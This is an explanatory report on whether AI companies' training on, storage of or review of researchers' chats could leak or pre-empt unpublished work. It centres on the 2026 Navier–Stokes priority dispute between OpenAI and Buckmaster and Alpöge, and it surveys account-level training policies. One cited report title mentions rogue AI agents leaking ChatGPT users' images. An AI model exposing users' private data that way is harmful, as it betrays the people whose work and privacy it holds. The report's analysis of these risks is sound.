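# Whether AI systems trained on researchers' conversations could leak or anticipate unpublished work

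## How private research could reach a model, and the terms needed

Many researchers now do part of their work in AI tools that companies run, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding assistant Codex, or Anthropic's Claude. Each tool runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a piece of writing. The companies may train later models on what people type into these tools, and they have also begun using their models to make discoveries. A company's model might therefore produce a result that somebody else had worked out privately and not yet published.

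A mathematician might spend a year working on one problem with an AI assistant, pasting in drafts, asking it to check a lemma, uploading a file of failed attempts and explaining why its latest suggestion doesn't work. The company that runs the assistant may then hold a fuller record of the project, including the dead ends, than any journal will print. This record is conversation data, which means anything users type, upload or generate in an AI product, including coding sessions, files and feedback ratings. Much of it is also unpublished work, meaning results, drafts, methods or research directions that their creators have not released.

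Her habits are not unusual. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reported that about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), also from OpenAI, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average participant's scientific messages. When developing a specific research question, the scientists typically brought the question or idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. They had chosen to join the plan, so the sample probably overstates how much the average scientist confides in a chatbot.

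Unpublished work can also reach a model when someone other than its author shares it. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in that study used AI to assess manuscripts. Grant reviewers who upload confidential applications create the same risk, and some funders, including the Wellcome Trust, forbid this.

### How a model is made

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which turn a passage of text into a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). Training means adjusting the weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the company runs the model over trillions of words of general text, such as websites, books and code. For a passage w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the training process adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

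−[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + log p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …]

The sum is small when the model assigned high probability to the words that came next. Most of a model's general knowledge comes from this stage.

Post-training covers the later stages, which shape behaviour and skill. The company typically first trains the model to imitate good answers, then collects people's judgements of which answers are better and trains it to produce answers like the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning, a part of post-training that has been especially useful for mathematics and coding, the model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The checker may be a program that runs code or verifies a proof, or a second model trained to predict human ratings.

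Conversation data could enter at any of these points. A company could add transcripts to the pretraining text. It could also select good exchanges, have a model clean or rewrite them, and use the results as examples to imitate. A user's thumbs-up could help train the model that does the scoring. Even a question without an answer has some value for reinforcement learning. A lemma that the mathematician typed in but failed to prove makes a good practice problem for the model, provided that some checker can verify a proof.

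Companies publish little about which of these things they do. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations unless they opt out, but it doesn't say at which stage this training happens. The stage affects how large a share of the training data a conversation makes up. Suppose the mathematician's draft runs to 10,000 words. It would be one part in a billion of a pretraining set of ten trillion words, but one part in 100,000 of a post-training set of a billion words, a share ten thousand times larger. Share of the data is only a crude guide to influence, since repetition and unusual wording matter too.

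When a researcher types a draft into a conversation, it becomes part of the context, the text that the model processes before each reply. The model's weights do not change, so it does not learn from the draft during the conversation. Memory features usually work similarly, by saving notes and adding them to the same user's later contexts. Training can carry her idea to a stranger only if the company trains a model after she typed it in, so the dates of the conversation and the training are evidence in any dispute about training.

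### Storing, searching, reading and analysing

A provider that promises not to train on a conversation may still store it or let staff read it. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), which summarises an article by Tom Howarth in *Science*, notes that agreements may treat training, retention, review and de-identified analysis separately.

A company can store text indefinitely for other purposes without training a model on it. OpenAI may keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, but does not train on it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that stores business customers' data to detect misuse, on cloud infrastructure that the customer controls.

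However, stored text can be searched without training a model on it. An employee with the right permissions could pull up one person's sessions by account or keyword. So could an agent (a model that acts through tools such as file access and code) if somebody had connected it to the store.

People also routinely read conversations. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

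Removing names protects researchers less than it might seem to. De-identified data lacks the details that point to a person, but it can still contain that person's ideas, such as a proof strategy.

Software can also analyse conversations in bulk without anyone reading them. According to 许, OpenAI's team used a tool to classify the messages in its study of scientists and did not read each one. In an earlier study of general ChatGPT use, described by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, no member of the research team saw the content of users' messages. These methods protect individuals fairly well, but Howarth's worry is that they can still yield knowledge about a field. An analysis of many conversations might show which problems are attracting attention, where people are stuck and which lines of work look close to a breakthrough. In a specialism with a dozen active researchers, three of them asking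 about the same odd problem would stand out. Howarth raises this as a possibility and does not claim that any company has done it.

### Four routes to somebody else's result

Suppose now that a company's model produces the mathematician's theorem before she publishes it. There are four ways that could have happened.

The model may have repeated her text. Memorization means that a model has stored particular training text and can reproduce it, and extraction means getting the model to output that text. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalls asking someone at OpenAI whether a secret key pasted into Codex might one day appear in a stranger's session. The employee called this the "regurgitation" problem and assured him that the company takes great pains to prevent it, but would not describe how. Repetition is the easiest route to recognise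 from outside because the sentences or unusual notation match. If her draft has a wrong sign in one equation and the model's proof has the same error, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Training may instead have passed on her idea without her wording, which is idea leakage. Suppose her draft solves the problem with an unexpected change of variables. A model trained on the draft might then give that change of variables a somewhat higher probability when it works on a similar problem, and write out a proof in its own notation. An outsider would see a new text with a familiar key step. Training on thousands of expert sessions can also have a much more diffuse effect, making a model better at analysis in general without any particular idea being traceable to anyone. Public statements do not always separate the two effects. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which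 announced a solution to a famous problem about fluid flow, OpenAI wrote that it thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from two outside mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. That wording fits both a slight gain in general skill and the transfer of a decisive trick.

Another route is look-up, in which staff or agents open the stored sessions directly. They could paste the researcher's draft into a model's context or tell the model what to try. The result might resemble her text closely or hardly at all, because anyone who has read a proof can rewrite it. The best evidence of look-up would be the company's access records, which outsiders do not normally see. Opting out of training does not protect against look-up if the company still stores the text.

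The laboratory may also have reached the same result from public work, without ever having had her data, which is called anticipation. *AI开始"抢跑"，科研规则面临新考验* (张, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Resolution, thinks humanity's accumulated knowledge is enough for AI agents to keep making discoveries, and that scientists may repeatedly find that an AI reached the answer first.

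A rumour can make anticipation far more likely. Someone deciding whether to attack an old problem does not know whether current methods can solve it, and hearing that somebody has just solved it removes most of that doubt. OpenAI launched its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing that two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each, had been solved. Willison compares this with computer security, where hearing that a program has an unpatched flaw can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. A rumour carries information out of the private project, so a laboratory that acts on one has not worked in complete independence. But no restriction on training would have stopped that information from getting out, because it spread by gossip.

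Idea leakage, a discreet look-up and anticipation can each produce a correct proof in new wording whose central step the mathematician recognises. Shared sources make it even harder to tell which occurred. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams in the Navier–Stokes case relied heavily on a published strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so some resemblance between their proofs was likely regardless of what happened to anyone's data. The routes can also combine, as when a rumour prompts the choice of problem and earlier training supplies some of the skill used to solve it.

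Denials tend to cover one route at a time. A company can truthfully say that nobody looked up a user's data without saying whether it trained on that data, and vice versa. Tristan Buckmaster, one of the two mathematicians in the Navier–Stokes case, asked OpenAI about both. Scientific American reports that, by his account, OpenAI said "no" about access to his prompts and did not answer about training. OpenAI later denied that his prompts from the preceding two months could have influenced its system, through training or otherwise.

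### Priority, scooping and companies with two roles

Researchers care about the route because of priority, the credit for being first with a result. By convention, priority goes mainly to whoever makes the result public first, with some allowance for people who reach it independently at about the same time. Researchers are scooped when they lose that credit because someone else publishes first. Most researchers regard this as bad luck if the rival worked independently, but as misconduct if the rival learned the idea in confidence, for example as a referee, even if the resulting paper is identical.

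Companies that sell research tools and also do research have a conflict of interest, because they are entrusted with other people's drafts and gain from publishing first. Proving a customer's theorem would let an AI company demonstrate what its model can do. Many other firms store confidential documents, but the maker of a word processor, for example, would gain little from such a proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identified the central issue as whether researchers can safely use such companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

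A case in biology followed within weeks. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system. In this system, genes for certain reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) sit near repeated stretches of DNA that resemble those of the gene-editing system CRISPR. About 950 agents had spent 21 hours on more than 200,000 genetic sequences, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a doctoral student at the University of Copenhagen, objected that he and his colleagues had studied related enzymes since 2022 and had shared unpublished material with Claude during that work. He pointed to a marked overlap, including the repeats, but 张 reports that he had no proof the company had used his group's work. Anthropic replied that it had not known of any research describing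 the same finding, that Claude's contribution was to recognise the enzymes as part of a larger system, and that Claude does not train on users' conversations.

The overlap alone settles very little, because the repeats are in the DNA and anyone who searches the right sequences can find them without Rodríguez Mestre's drafts. If Anthropic's statement about training is correct, it rules out memorization and idea leakage from those conversations. It does not address look-up, but nobody has offered any evidence that look-up occurred.

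Pharyngula's blog post *The intellectual pick-pocket* (2026) likens an AI company in this position to a guest who joins a laboratory, sees its data, helps its members write up their results and then suddenly publishes a grand paper. The guest knows whose data it was, so the comparison fits look-up well. It fits idea leakage less well, because a company could train on a draft and later publish the idea without any employee having seen the draft or noticed the connection. The draft's author loses priority in both cases.

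Some scientists have already changed how they use AI. Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive epigenetics at the University of Münster, told reporters that she now uses it only to check code for errors, and first replaces the names of parameters and variables with generic labels, which hides what the experiment is about. A mathematician who wants a proof checked cannot hide her work this way, because checking the proof requires revealing the argument.

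## The Navier–Stokes dispute of September 2026 and three views of it

For about a year, Tristan Buckmaster, a professor of mathematics at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex while they tried to show that the equations of fluid motion can break down. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI staff told Buckmaster that one of the company's models had solved the most famous problem in the area. The two sides agree on most of the dates but disagree about how OpenAI treated the pair and whether the drafts could have helped its model.

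### What each side proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f,  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any external force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Friction tends to smooth a flow out, so blowup should be easier to find in the Euler equations, and most people in the field saw finding it there as a step towards Navier–Stokes.

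Much of the dispute concerns the force f. In the unforced problem f is zero, so the fluid must blow up through its own motion. In the forced problem the mathematician may choose f, but it must stay smooth right up to the blowup. Without that requirement the task would be trivial, because one could put any flow that reaches infinite speed into the equations and define f as whatever is left over. That remainder normally becomes infinite too, so the hard part is finding a flow whose huge terms cancel precisely enough to keep f smooth.

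The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under A and B, unforced flows always stay smooth, either in unbounded space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Under C and D, flows can break down in the same settings, and a smooth force may act on them. A forced blowup is therefore enough to win the prize, although it doesn't show whether an unforced fluid can blow up.

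Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose published strategy both teams used, had worked for several years on forced blowups. Tao (2026), a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, described their method as repeatedly adding small, localised, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow. The slower, larger motion amplifies each ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then the next one is added. The construction stays manageable because the ripples barely disturb the motion that amplifies them. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could do this only with forces of limited smoothness.

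Buckmaster and Alpöge extended the method to perfectly smooth forces. They published blowup results for flow through a porous medium, for the Boussinesq equations (in which buoyancy drives the fluid) and for the Euler equations in three dimensions. In the porous-medium paper, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu note that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and their coauthors had already used related mechanisms on a forced version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity. Anyone who read this literature could therefore see that work on forced equations was leading towards the prize problem.

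OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for the Euler equation* (2026) proves blowup without any force. This is stronger than the pair's Euler theorem, which allows a smooth force, because zero counts as a smooth force. OpenAI's other paper proves forced blowup for Navier–Stokes in both of the Clay Institute's settings. Neither side's Euler theorem implies the Navier–Stokes result, because blowup there must occur despite viscosity.

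### From the first drafts to 5 September

Progress was slow for most of the pair's year. By Buckmaster's account, they worked through the literature with Claude and Codex and improved on earlier results, up to and including the porous-medium theorem. On 15 August they obtained the Boussinesq and Euler results. Buckmaster found the first machine-written proof from Alpöge horrendous to read, but on 22 August they verified it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They spent the next two weeks trying to rewrite it so that a person could follow it.

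OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. On Tuesday 1 September, after hearing the rumours, its staff set the model to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. They gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received statements A and B and others C and D. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

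The staff also assigned some easier problems, including Euler. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on it and found the unforced blowup, which surprised the people running them. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. The staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from the groups and fed them back as new prompts. They switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

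The agents finished on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first launch. If the Euler agents started at the beginning, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes took less than 40 hours. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. Work on the problem used about 2.7 million messages and 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model writes). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

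Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes part would cost about $6.5 million. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI also told reporters that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. Few university mathematicians could spend even a hundredth of that on one problem.

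Meanwhile, word of the pair's work was spreading. A colleague told Buckmaster of a rumour that Anthropic had resolved a major open problem, and Alpöge received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI. On 3 September Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI to explain that the project was a personal collaboration and that they would soon post a paper together with its formal verification. The mathematician replied the same day, asking for details so that the two sides could avoid competing and offering computing power. The reply, as Buckmaster quoted it, did not mention that OpenAI's agents had by then been running for about two days.

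### The calls about credit

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, first made contact by texting Alpöge. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that he described a Navier–Stokes proof made "with very little human input" and offered to share everything, including the prompts. He added, "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan." OpenAI's staff then believed that the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, but learned otherwise on 6 September, when Bubeck and a colleague spoke to Buckmaster twice.

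Buckmaster says that what he learned on the calls contradicted the claim about human input. He learned that a whole team had worked on the problem, that it had begun with the unforced version and tried easier problems first, and that Codex had written the prompt he had seen. In its announcement two days later, OpenAI confirmed much of this, including that the team had tried easier problems and used Codex to write follow-up prompts. Bubeck replies that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so the team could not have contributed much mathematics. Both accounts can be true if the team mainly chose which directions the agents explored and which of their ideas to pass on.

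Buckmaster says OpenAI made two offers. Under the first, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post the Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster alone would write the paper on the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had found it. He says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Buckmaster refused both offers.

Bubeck says he never asked for Alpöge's name to be removed from Alpöge's own work. He says the two sides were brainstorming, and one option was for Buckmaster to lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof. Bubeck remarked that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee", because he thought it inappropriate for a rival's employee to be an author of OpenAI's result. Buckmaster also describes the second offer as being about the Navier–Stokes paper, not the pair's Euler paper, so he and Bubeck may be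 describing the same request, though they disagree over whether it was a demand. Alpöge, who was not on the calls, later wrote that OpenAI had offered a Millennium Prize if he came off the paper.

On the second call, Buckmaster said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as planned, and Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Two days later, Bubeck apologised for the wording and said he had withdrawn the remark on the spot, after Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Bubeck within half an hour, writing that the company had offered to let the pair publish first, to suggest that they receive the prize, and to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewrite.

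No independent inquiry has tested either account of these conversations. Even if Buckmaster's account is fully accurate, it describes how OpenAI's staff negotiated and reveals little about how the model found its proof.

Buckmaster and Alpöge published their three results on the night of 7–8 September, much earlier than they had planned. Buckmaster apologised for the state of the Euler paper, which he called AI slop. OpenAI published later on 8 September and recognised the pair's priority on forced Euler. It said it would not claim the prize.

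### What the two sides said about the data

The argument over data started with a question in Buckmaster's statement. He had asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. He also wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data, and added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." OpenAI's answers changed over the next three days.

| Date | Who spoke | On access to the pair's work | On training |
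|---|---|---|---|
| 6 September | OpenAI staff, as Buckmaster recalls the calls | The model did not look up user data | No answer |
| 8 September | OpenAI, in its announcement | Neither researchers nor agents saw the work before its release | Unlikely, but OpenAI "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's usage helped improve its models |
| 8 September | Bubeck, to reporters | "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models" | A general denial that the pair's work had any influence |
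| 9 September | OpenAI, to the New York Times | Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not have influenced the system in any way | The same denial, explicitly including training |

The last of these is the firmest. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes OpenAI as saying "categorically" that such influence was impossible. The denial covers the period from about 9 July, two months before 9 September, which includes the breakthrough of 15 August, the Lean verification and all the rewriting that followed. If it is true, the new model cannot have learned the pair's Euler proof from Buckmaster's Codex sessions, which was the most damaging possibility.

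However, the project lasted about a year, so the denial doesn't cover roughly the first ten months. In that time the pair worked through the literature and improved on earlier results. They may also have drafted the porous-medium theorem, in which they first got from rough forces to smooth ones. Buckmaster says only that this theorem came before the August results, so it could date from before or after 9 July. Any sessions in which they settled on the forced route probably also took place in those first ten months.

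It's hard to say how useful this older material would have been to a model. Much of it built on papers that OpenAI's agents could read. But the papers could not have supplied a record of which extensions failed or, perhaps, the first version of the step to smooth forces. Older sessions could also have reached the new model indirectly, for instance if OpenAI trained an earlier model on them and then used that model to write training examples.

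The denial also names only Buckmaster, although he had asked about "our sessions". If Alpöge used Codex through his own account, the denial doesn't cover Alpöge's prompts. It also doesn't cover anything either of them typed into ChatGPT. This may be reading too much into a sentence written for a newspaper, but OpenAI could have closed these gaps by naming both men and the whole year.

OpenAI's statements of 8 and 9 September do not contradict each other, since the first concerned all data from the pair's use of its products and the second concerned two months of Codex prompts. The second may have covered only two months because the conversations available for training stopped at some date before July, or because OpenAI was answering the accusation people were making about the August proof. The sentence it gave the newspaper includes no reason for the limit.

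In a post that eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* reproduces, Buckmaster quoted the sentence in OpenAI's announcement about training since 28 August. He took it as an admission that OpenAI had used data from after the pair's discovery, and asked whether it was ethical to use a customer's data to scoop that customer. But the date training began doesn't show when the data was collected, and a model that began training on 28 August could have learned only from year-old text.

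It is also unclear whether OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on the sessions. The company trains on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on those from enterprise accounts. Live Science could not establish which kind of account Buckmaster had. He has said that he pays for his group's tools out of his research funds, which would be possible with either.

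### The unforced proofs of 20 November

A little over ten weeks later, the pair published stronger theorems. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had proved blowup for the Euler equations without a force, and that Alpöge and Buckmaster had done the same for Navier–Stokes. Both proofs were produced with heavy use of AI and have Lean versions. The Navier–Stokes theorem settles whether a fluid can blow up without an external force, which OpenAI's forced result had left open.

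Their Navier–Stokes proof starts with a computer calculation of an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales. They then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao calls this one of the expected paths to the result, and says the paper still needs work before it reads like a professional proof.

The November theorems show that the pair and their AI tools could prove results well beyond forced Euler. The theorems don't show how OpenAI's model found its proof in September, and they don't change OpenAI's priority on the forced problem.

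### The case against training on conversations

People can worry about training without believing that anyone at OpenAI stole anything. Willison complains that AI companies say they use data to "improve model performance" without explaining what that means. He used to ask whether a competitor could learn his company's plans by asking ChatGPT six months after he had brainstormed there. Since September he has asked a harder question: if he partly solved a Millennium problem with ChatGPT's help, how likely is it that his work would shape a later model that helped somebody else finish first? A filter that stops a model from repeating users' text would not protect him from being beaten in this way.

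The Navier–Stokes case fits this fear closely. Two experts put a year of drafts into an OpenAI product, and OpenAI then trained a model that was suddenly much better at mathematics. Within days the model solved the next problem in the same line of work, using an approach that, as far as Buckmaster knew, almost nobody else was working on. OpenAI could not at first rule out that the experts' data had helped. Only OpenAI knows what went into the training, so users with this worry cannot check. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation into how the work began. The Belgian Mathematical Society's *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), a commentary by an unnamed researcher, raises both the possible use of private data and the unequal power of academics and companies with enormous computing resources.

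OpenAI had a poor reputation among mathematicians before the dispute. In August, three of them complained about how the company had presented ten results from Astra. One, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, said a result on sphere packing relied on a paper he had published in 2016. That complaint was about credit for public work, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI misuses private data, but it probably made people more likely to suspect the company.

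Joseph Perla, the chief executive of TrustedRouter, which makes software compatible with OpenAI's, made a much stronger accusation. He told Axios that all the AI labs "read your chats and copy ideas" daily, as Smithsonian Magazine reported. Perla was accusing people of deliberately taking customers' ideas, whereas Willison's worry is about a side effect of training. Perla cites no example, document or witness in the quoted remarks. Paid reviewers do read some chats to rate the replies, but that isn't evidence that anyone copies proofs.

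Without Perla's claim, the case rests mainly on timing and on OpenAI's own caution. Both are reasons to ask for the records, but they are weak evidence that the drafts made a difference, because a very capable model working from published papers might have produced the same sequence of events.

### The case that the suspicion is unfair

OpenAI attributes its result to a much better model and an enormous amount of computing power. Noam Brown, a researcher there, wrote that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. He acknowledged that OpenAI's monitoring used to run only on released products and not during evaluations, which slightly weakens that assurance.

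The Euler result supports this side because OpenAI's agents proved the unforced theorem, while the pair published only the forced one. The agents therefore can't simply have copied the published theorem's proof from a draft. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck said the model solved Euler by totally different means. The Navier–Stokes agents then built on that Euler proof. Bubeck accepted that the final Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but a similar method was already in print. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) traces OpenAI's strategy to work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, which OpenAI's paper cites.

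Buckmaster was suspicious mainly because of the word "forced", which he called "a bright red flag". He argued that nobody arrives at the forced route in a few days by giving a model the problem statement. But the official problem statement includes versions C and D, which permit a force, and OpenAI says it gave agents every version. That explains why some agents were looking for a forced blowup, but not how they constructed one. The published papers and the stored copy of the internet may help explain the construction.

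When Alpöge began to read OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, he wrote that so far it looked closer to another Euler proof he and Buckmaster had than to the one they had published. He did not allege a leak. If his first impression is right, comparing OpenAI's proof only with the published paper would miss the closest match.

Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, was the most prominent outsider to call the insinuation about training unfair. He wrote that OpenAI did not train on the pair's input, but gave no source. He posted this before OpenAI published its announcement, which was more cautious. He also said that OpenAI's AI had pursued its path partly because of rumours about a strategy that might work. This conceded more than OpenAI's own account, which mentions only rumours that somebody had solved the problems.

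Other researchers were working on the Euler equations at the same time. Within three hours of the pair's announcement, Anima Anandkumar of the California Institute of Technology and two colleagues announced a candidate for unforced Euler blowup. They had used a neural network built around the equations of physics and had worked on the problem for much of the year. Tao thought their result still lacked a rigorous demonstration of stability. Even so, the timing shows that several groups could get close to the same goal in the same week without a leak. But Anandkumar's group did not use a force, so the timing doesn't show that others were about to take the forced route.

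### The case that the rumour mattered most

Both sides may have spent too long on the training question. OpenAI and Altman agree that a rumour set off the effort. "We were curious if ours could do it too," Altman wrote. Willison worries about training, but his main reading is that OpenAI heard AI had solved some Millennium problems, saw a chance to show off its latest model, and didn't think hard about how it would look to scoop people who had used its products for most of a year. Tao also warned that rumours alone can now start such efforts.

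This view doesn't depend on the disputed facts about training data, since the rumour could have reached OpenAI whatever the company trained on. Without the rumour, OpenAI might not have chosen that week to spend millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes. It might well have tried the Millennium problems at some point anyway, since its other stated reason for the launch was the jump in its model's ability.

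The rumour was also wrong. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, spent days trying to find its source. He had first heard it third-hand from an OpenAI employee, and none of the OpenAI staff spreading it could trace it to anyone outside the company. He later learned that the original rumour was that Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, to be true. Nobody had solved either problem at the time. Proving Navier–Stokes "true" would mean proving statement A or B, that fluids always stay smooth, which is the opposite of what the pair were trying to show.

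If that was all OpenAI heard, the rumour gave it a reason to try but no hint of the method, and pointed it in the wrong direction. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI heard more. Alpöge's tips were about information on the pair's actual progress, and Bryan also wrote of a rumoured strategy. A text message such as "they are using a smooth force" could save a team much searching. Neither man has identified what was passed on or who received it.

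The rumour can't explain the success by itself. OpenAI set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems in the same week and for the same reason, but its announcement claims a solution only to Navier–Stokes, even though the rumour also involved the Hodge conjecture. Something made Navier–Stokes easier for the model than the other problems. The obvious candidates are the forced strategy in the published literature and the agents' own success with Euler. The evidence OpenAI has released doesn't rule out that leaked details or training on the pair's drafts also helped.

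### The facts that would decide between them

OpenAI and Buckmaster could settle some of the disagreement by disclosing records of which products and plans the pair used and whether the settings permitted training. For the months before July, OpenAI would also have to say whether any of the sessions went into a training set, since permission to use data doesn't show that anybody used it.

Even confirmation that the model trained on the draft would not settle Willison's question, because a model might train on a draft without picking up its central idea. Those who fear training consider it realistic that a model would pick up the idea, while those who call the suspicion unfair consider this a remote possibility or irrelevant here. Whatever happened in this case, researchers can test on other models whether training on a draft has this effect.

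The defenders' position also depends on whether a strong model could have found the proof from public papers alone. If models regularly reach results that nobody has given them, the September timing needs little further explanation. If they rarely do, the overlap with the pair's work is more suspicious, although comparing the finished proofs may not show whether one was borrowed from the other or both came from the same earlier work.

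The rumour's importance depends on what OpenAI's staff had heard by the time they wrote each prompt. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts during the September talks. If the company released the agents' logs, outsiders could see when the first group began to build on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, and whether the idea came from an agent's reading or a person's instruction.

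## Which conversations are used for training

Whether a company trains on a conversation usually depends on the user's type of account, which is why Buckmaster's account type matters. If two mathematicians paste the same draft into the same model, the company may train on one copy but not the other.

### Personal accounts

Training on conversations is on by default for ChatGPT's Free and Plus plans, and also for Pro, which costs $200 a month. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains how to turn it off with the setting labelled "Improve the model for everyone".

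Anthropic later adopted a similar system. Until August 2025, it generally did not train Claude on consumers' chats. It then announced that it would start doing so on the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions in Claude Code, its programming assistant. Existing users saw a pop-up about the new terms. To refuse training, they had to turn off a switch labelled "You can help improve Claude", as MacRumors reported in *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). The deadline for choosing was originally 28 September, but Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gives 8 October. After that date, users had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

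Anthropic says it trains on chats only if users choose to allow it. That is accurate, but it counts anyone who clicked "accept" without noticing the training switch as having chosen. The terms, as quoted in MPG One's *Does Anthropic train on your data*, allow Anthropic to train on users' content "unless you opt out of training".

In the enzyme dispute, Anthropic reportedly told Rodríguez Mestre that Claude does not train on users' conversations, which is broader than its terms. The statement is true, with a few exceptions, for commercial accounts and for consumers who have turned training off, but not for consumers who have left it on. So it rules out training on his group's unpublished material only if the group used a commercial account or had turned training off.

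Most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, as Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). Google's Gemini did so in 2025, and users could refuse only by turning off the setting that saved their chat history. With that setting off, Google still stored chats for up to 72 hours. It normally deleted chats after 18 months, but if human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. xAI also trained on consumers' chats with its chatbot Grok by default in 2025, and let them refuse.

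### Business, API and university accounts

By default, OpenAI does not train on conversations from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu (its plan for universities), or on text sent through its API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Anthropic exempts Claude for Work, Claude for Education and its API from training. In 2025 Google made the same promise to organisations. It also promised not to use text from the paid version of its API to improve its products, but it could use text from the free version.

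Whether a coding session can be used for training generally depends on the account. MPG One points out that a Claude Code session on a personal login is consumer data, while the same session through a company's API key is not. A research group whose members log in differently could therefore unintentionally leave part of its project open to training.

Organisations can change this default. OpenAI lets them share their API inputs and outputs for evaluation and training, for one project or for the whole organisation. Anthropic trains on commercial customers' sessions if they join its Development Partner Program, according to the commercial version of Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. In both cases an administrator may make the decision, and a postdoc who types in a proof may never know about it.

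In July 2026 OpenAI launched a programme that gives some academics this protection for free. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promises 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers access to its best models through 2027, starting with 10,000 in the first summer. OpenAI does not train on their data by default. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* reported that each participant gets a year of access roughly equivalent to the Pro plan. The programme's default is safer than that of a paid Pro subscription.

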